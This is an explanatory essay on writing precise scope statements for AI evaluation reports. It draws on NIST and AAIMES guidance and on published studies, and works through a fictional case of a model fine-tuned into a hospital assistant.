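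Official guidance on automated tests concentrates on keeping claims narrow. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026. ExecutiveGov reports that the draft advises evaluators to quantify uncertainty, qualify their claims and avoid generalising beyond what a benchmark was meant to cover. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AAIMES) built on the draft in July. Its *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators to define what they are measuring in advance and acknowledge what they exclude, since the definition limits what they can later claim. The guide itself lists six kinds of evaluation it doesn't cover, including attacks on safeguards, and points to other guidance for several of them.

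The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) criticizes the draft for not specifying what should trigger a new evaluation and for overlooking non-technical readers. NIST wrote the draft mainly for technical staff, but a hospital's purchasing committee may have to act on the evaluation results.

Inherited claims get less attention than exclusions. The assumptions in an audit card usually concern test design, for example that a set of questions is a fair stand-in for a real danger. An auditor could describe all of these and still forget to mention a factual claim from a party with an interest in the result, such as the laboratory's statement that the tested checkpoint was the one it would release.

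### How often reports leave these things out

Staufer and colleagues checked 20 reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and early 2025, against their template.

| What a report could disclose | Reports that did, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 18 |
| Assumptions | 12 |
| The auditors' expertise | 12 |
| The auditors' access, computing resources or time | 7 |
| How the company chose the auditors, conflicts of interest or contracts | 3 |
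| What would make the findings obsolete | 0 |

Even the three reports that discussed selection or contracts mostly covered the people who provided human comparison scores, not the auditors. Practice also varied within a single company. Four Google DeepMind documents had average scores between 0.56 and 1.44 on a scale from 0 to 2.

Rules and company policies may partly explain these omissions. Of 21 governance frameworks, only eight required or recommended disclosure about the integrity of the process, and only two required or recommended it for auditors' access and resources. Some evaluators have since improved. For example, METR's 2026 reports routinely describe access and control over publication.

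Ghosh and colleagues examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Undisclosed differences in settings might explain this, but nobody can check without knowing the settings.

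The typical benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the items in the scheme. That figure depends partly on how many items the scheme includes, and the software could have missed some information, so it doesn't mean that 89% of the important facts were missing.

### A minimum list

A scope statement needs at least eleven items. Seven correspond to the parts of an evaluator's claim: property, system, conditions, date, method, confidence and reliance. The other four are the basis, the exclusions, the representations and who controlled publication.

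| Item | What the writer states |
|---|---|
| Claim | One property, in terms that someone could measure |
| System | The exact version, with its instructions, harness, tools and safeguards |
| Conditions | Dates, kind of user, languages, budget and number of attempts |
| Method | What the evaluator did, and who or what graded the results |
| Basis | Tested, reviewed from documents, taken on another party's word, or not examined |
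| Exclusions with reasons | What readers might expect the work to cover but it didn't, and why |
| Representations relied on | Who said what, and which conclusion fails if they were wrong |
| Control over publication | Who paid, who could edit, delay or block the report, and what they changed |
| Confidence | The margin of error, and the doubts it leaves out |
| Expiry | A date, and the events that would end the conclusion sooner |
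| Intended readers | Who may rely on the statement, and for which decision |

A margin of error is not enough to justify confidence in a benchmark result, because it usually covers only how the score might vary on similar questions, not whether the benchmark was badly chosen. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a companion publication on statistics, warns that benchmark reports may rely on unstated assumptions or confuse different kinds of performance.

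The writer can decide which exclusions to list by starting with what the product is for. The hospital's assistant answers questions about symptoms, medicines and appointments, so the statement needs a claim or an exclusion for each. The writer can then add differences between the test and real use, such as language or missing tools.

It is better to write the exclusions before testing begins. Otherwise, an evaluator who finds bad results for one group of questions can drop that group and call the omission a matter of scope. If the scope has to change during the work, the statement should give the date and the reason.

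### Three statements for one product

The statements below are as fictional as the rest of the Alder case. The evaluator could have written:

> We tested whether Alder helps people make or handle pathogens. Over two weeks in February 2026, we put 400 written questions to one checkpoint, without tools and with one attempt at each, and biologists graded the answers. Alder refused 300 questions and answered 94 wrongly, so we learned more about its refusals than about its knowledge. We have high confidence in this result for plain questions, but low confidence that it holds for a determined expert. The laboratory told us it would release this checkpoint, whose hash we give below. If it released a different one, our result doesn't apply. We read the laboratory's account of how it removed pathogen research from the training data, but we didn't inspect the data. We didn't have time to attack the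 safeguards, and we didn't test medical advice because the laboratory hired us to test biology. The laboratory paid us. It couldn't block this report, but it could remove confidential details, and it removed our sample questions. We wrote this report to help the laboratory decide whether to release Alder. The result expires on 31 August 2026, or earlier if anyone alters the weights or adds a tool.

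The software company adds its own work in June and keeps the two models separate:

> Alder-Clinic is our fine-tuned version of Alder. Our copy of Alder had the same hash as the file that an evaluator tested for help with pathogens. Fine-tuning may have changed that result, and nobody has repeated the test on Alder-Clinic. In June 2026, we gave Alder-Clinic 300 descriptions of medical emergencies in English, with our standard instructions and no tools. Nurses graded the answers. Alder-Clinic recommended urgent care every time, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1% for similar descriptions. The laboratory told us that Alder's training data contained no patient records, but we can't check this. We didn't test other languages, because we had no nurses who could grade them. We didn't test advice about medicines, because we expected each hospital's pharmacists to do that. We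 wrote this statement, and no outsider reviewed it. The statement expires on 31 December 2026, or earlier if anyone changes the model or its instructions or connects a tool. Hospitals may use it to decide whether Alder-Clinic is worth testing, but not to skip their own tests.

The hospital connects Alder-Clinic to its booking system and tests the connected system in September. Before opening the assistant to patients, it compares each party's basis for its claims about each property.

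| Property | Evaluator | Software company | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder refuses or fails plain questions about pathogens | Tested | Reviewed from documents | Reviewed from documents |
| Alder-Clinic does the same | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| The laboratory released the file that the evaluator tested | Taken on the laboratory's word | Tested, by comparing hashes | Taken on the company's word |
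| Alder's training data contained no patient records | Not examined | Taken on the laboratory's word | Taken on the company's word |
| The assistant recognises emergencies described in English | Not examined | Tested without tools | Tested with the booking tool |
| It recognises emergencies described in other languages | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| It offers a same-day appointment to patients who need one | Not examined | Not examined | Tested |
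| Its advice about medicines is correct | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |

Medicines are one of the three subjects the assistant is supposed to handle, but nobody tested its advice about them. The evaluator was hired to test biology, the company left medicines to each hospital's pharmacists, and the hospital assumed that a company selling a medical assistant would have tested its advice on medicines. The company named the pharmacists in its statement, but that helps only if someone at the hospital tells them.

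On patient records, the laboratory and the software company seem to agree, but the company is only repeating what the laboratory told it.

Some gaps don't need a new test. Someone who wants help with pathogens can download Alder itself, so testing whether the hospital's assistant gives such help is not urgent. The hospital can offer the assistant only in English for now, which covers the gap in languages. It could have its pharmacists test the assistant on questions about medicines, or instruct the assistant to refer those questions to a pharmacist.

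Suppose it chooses the referral. The new instruction could affect the emergency results, because a patient who has taken too many tablets is asking about medicines and also describing an emergency. The assistant might now send that patient to a pharmacist instead of an ambulance. The hospital therefore has to repeat its emergency test with overdoses included, after which it can write:

> In September 2026, we tested the assistant as patients will use it, with our instructions and booking tool. Our clinicians wrote 300 descriptions of emergencies in English, including overdoses, and graded the answers. The assistant missed one. Our standard allows it to miss 2%, and the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for similar descriptions is about 1.6%. It also offered a same-day appointment in all 200 cases that needed one, so the upper bound on that failure rate is about 1.5%. We rely on the software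 company to tell us which model the assistant uses. We also rely on the company's statement, passed on from the laboratory, that Alder's training data contained no patient records. Nobody has tested the assistant's advice about medicines, so we have told it to refer routine questions about them to a pharmacist. Nobody has tested it in other languages, so we offer it only in English. We paid for these tests, and the software company could not change this statement. This statement expires on 31 March 2027, or earlier if the company changes the model or we change the instructions or tools. Our clinical safety committee may use it to decide whether to open the assistant to adult patients.

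### Four phrases rewritten

| Vague phrase | A precise version |
|---|---|
| "Independently tested" | "An outside evaluator, paid by the laboratory, designed its own test of whether Alder helps with pathogens. The laboratory could redact the report but not block it." |
| "No evidence of missed emergencies" | "Alder-Clinic missed none of 300 emergencies described in English. It could still miss up to about 1% of similar ones." |
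| "Built on a safety-evaluated model" | "Built on Alder, which an evaluator tested for help with pathogens before we fine-tuned it. Nobody has repeated that test on Alder-Clinic." |
| "Meets the standard" | "In September 2026, our clinicians found that the assistant met our emergency standard, which allows it to miss 2% of emergencies. The standard doesn't cover medicines." |

"Independently tested" can describe different contributions. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says that outside assessments may help confirm a company's claims, bring methodological independence or supplement the company's expertise. A consultant who reruns the company's own test might confirm its score but wouldn't discover that it was the wrong test. A scope statement should therefore identify who designed the test.

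A statement that there is "no evidence of" a problem can be true whether a thorough search found nothing or nobody searched. The hospital could honestly say it had no evidence that the assistant gives bad advice about medicines. The phrase is informative only with a description of the search and of how large a problem the search could have missed.

What "meets the standard" means depends on who wrote the standard and what it covers. If the software company had written a standard that required only polite answers, Alder-Clinic could meet it while missing half of all emergencies.

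### Do readers notice the wording?

Long caveats often go unread. In an experiment by Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 543 students signed up for a fictitious social network. They spent an average of 51 seconds on terms of service that should have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and 98% missed clauses including one that required giving up a first-born child as payment. A purchasing committee has more reason to read carefully than the students did, but the hospital's patients may not.

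Careful readers may not notice differences in assurance either. In 2009, Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart published an experiment in which business students read sustainability reports with different kinds of assurance. Assurance made the reports seem more reliable, but whether it was limited or reasonable had no significant effect on its own. The level mattered only in combination with the provider. Readers were more confident in reasonable assurance when it came from a large accounting firm than when it came from a specialist consultant. One experiment with students can't settle the question, but it is a reason not to rely on the word "limited" to warn a hospital.

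Evidence about readers of AI evaluations is thinner. Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts. Some said policymakers lack time and technical background and often read evaluation reports only at a high level. These experts were describing other people's habits, and nobody tested what those readers understood.

Research on the expectations gap also suggests a limit to what better wording can achieve. In a 1993 study in New Zealand, Porter examined the gap between what the public expected of auditors and what it thought they did. About 34% of the gap came from unreasonable expectations, 50% from duties the public could reasonably expect but auditors' standards didn't require, and 16% from auditors seeming to fall short of their existing duties. Clearer reports can correct unreasonable expectations, but most of the gap called for different standards or better work.

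The same is true of the hospital's patients. They can reasonably expect that somebody has tested the advice they get about medicines. They would learn from a clear caveat that nobody has, but the advice would be no safer.

### Layered disclosure

One answer to long caveats is to publish different versions for different readers. In Canada's advice for the AAIMES Network, the public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can see more sensitive material, and the developer gets the detailed findings it needs to fix problems. Brundage and colleagues would give a company's board the full audit report and let the company publish a summary that the auditor attests is fair. Ghosh and colleagues display the same records differently for researchers and policymakers.

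The hospital's statement is for its safety committee. Its leaflet for patients could be much shorter:

> This assistant can tell you how urgently you need care, and it can book appointments. It missed 1 of the 300 emergencies in our test. It can't advise you about medicines, so please ask a pharmacist. If you think your life is in danger, call an ambulance without asking the assistant first.

The leaflet leaves out hashes, training data and the evaluator because a patient can't use that information. It also leaves out the February test, because mentioning it might make the assistant seem safer than anyone has shown it to be. It keeps the exclusion that could change what a patient does.

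Shortening a scope statement brings back some of the original danger, because whoever writes the summary can drop the inconvenient parts. An auditor's attestation helps only if the auditor checks the summary for missing exclusions as well as false statements. It also helps to put the limit in the same sentence as the claim, because a caveat on page 40 gets lost without anyone deciding to remove it. Anyone who quotes "missed none of 300 emergencies described in English" has to cut words deliberately to broaden the claim.

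### Honest descriptions of weak work

An evaluator could fill in all eleven items accurately after spending only an afternoon on the evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM addresses the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluation. Staufer and colleagues also scored only how thoroughly reports disclosed information, so a report could earn full marks for review by disclosing that it had no review and justifying why. A high transparency score therefore can't show that a test was good.

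A scope statement makes weak work easier to recognise. Corporate Compliance Insights suggests four questions for companies that receive evaluation results: what the evaluators were trying to learn, why they chose those measurements, what assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what they didn't test. A purchasing committee can answer all four from a good statement and then compare the answers with how it plans to use the product. If the exclusions cover the product's main use, the committee should treat the product as untested for that use.

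The people who write the statement should do the same. A company that sells an assistant for questions about medicines but excludes medicines from its testing is advertising a use it hasn't tested. Rewording the statement won't fix that, so the company has to run the test or stop advertising that use.

### Templates and box-ticking

Brundage and colleagues warn that when a measure becomes a target, people work towards the measure instead of the outcome it was meant to track. An evaluator under pressure could produce a complete but useless scope statement by writing "limited resources" beside every exclusion and "moderate" beside every claim. Canada's advice for the AAIMES Network similarly says that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming or limit innovation.

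Templates also take time to fill in. Ghosh and colleagues say that checklists are a heavy burden and have not been widely adopted. Their software saves work by filling in records from published sources and accepting incomplete records. But it can only collect published information, and the reason for an exclusion is unlikely to appear anywhere unless the evaluator writes it down.

A short list with free text is probably the best compromise. Writers can leave an item blank, as long as the blank stays visible. A colleague who wasn't involved in the work could then read the draft and try to tell whether the hospital's system is the one the evaluator tested, and what would make the result lapse. If the colleague can't tell, the statement isn't finished, even if every item is filled in.

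### Details that are dangerous to publish

Some details would help attackers or spoil future tests if published. The AAIMES Network names three kinds: datasets with safety-critical information, methods for defeating safeguards, and test questions that could end up in a later model's training data. It suggests that, instead of publishing a sensitive dataset, evaluators describe how they built and validated it, and possibly give invented examples. To keep test questions out of training data, evaluators may have to withhold a large proportion of them.

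Exclusions can be sensitive too. If the evaluator writes that nobody tested Alder's safeguards in a particular language, an attacker learns which language to try first. The public version could say that the tests covered only some languages, while the laboratory and a government institute get the list. The evaluator has to weigh withholding the list against the needs of customers who speak the untested languages, and the hospital would have good reason to ask for it.

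When details can't be made public, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer share them with an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. Readers then depend on the third party's word, so it should also state what its judgment is based on. "We reviewed the withheld material" could mean that someone read a two-page summary. A more useful statement would be: "We read all 400 questions and the grading scheme, and agree that they cover the topics listed above. We did not check the biologists' grades."
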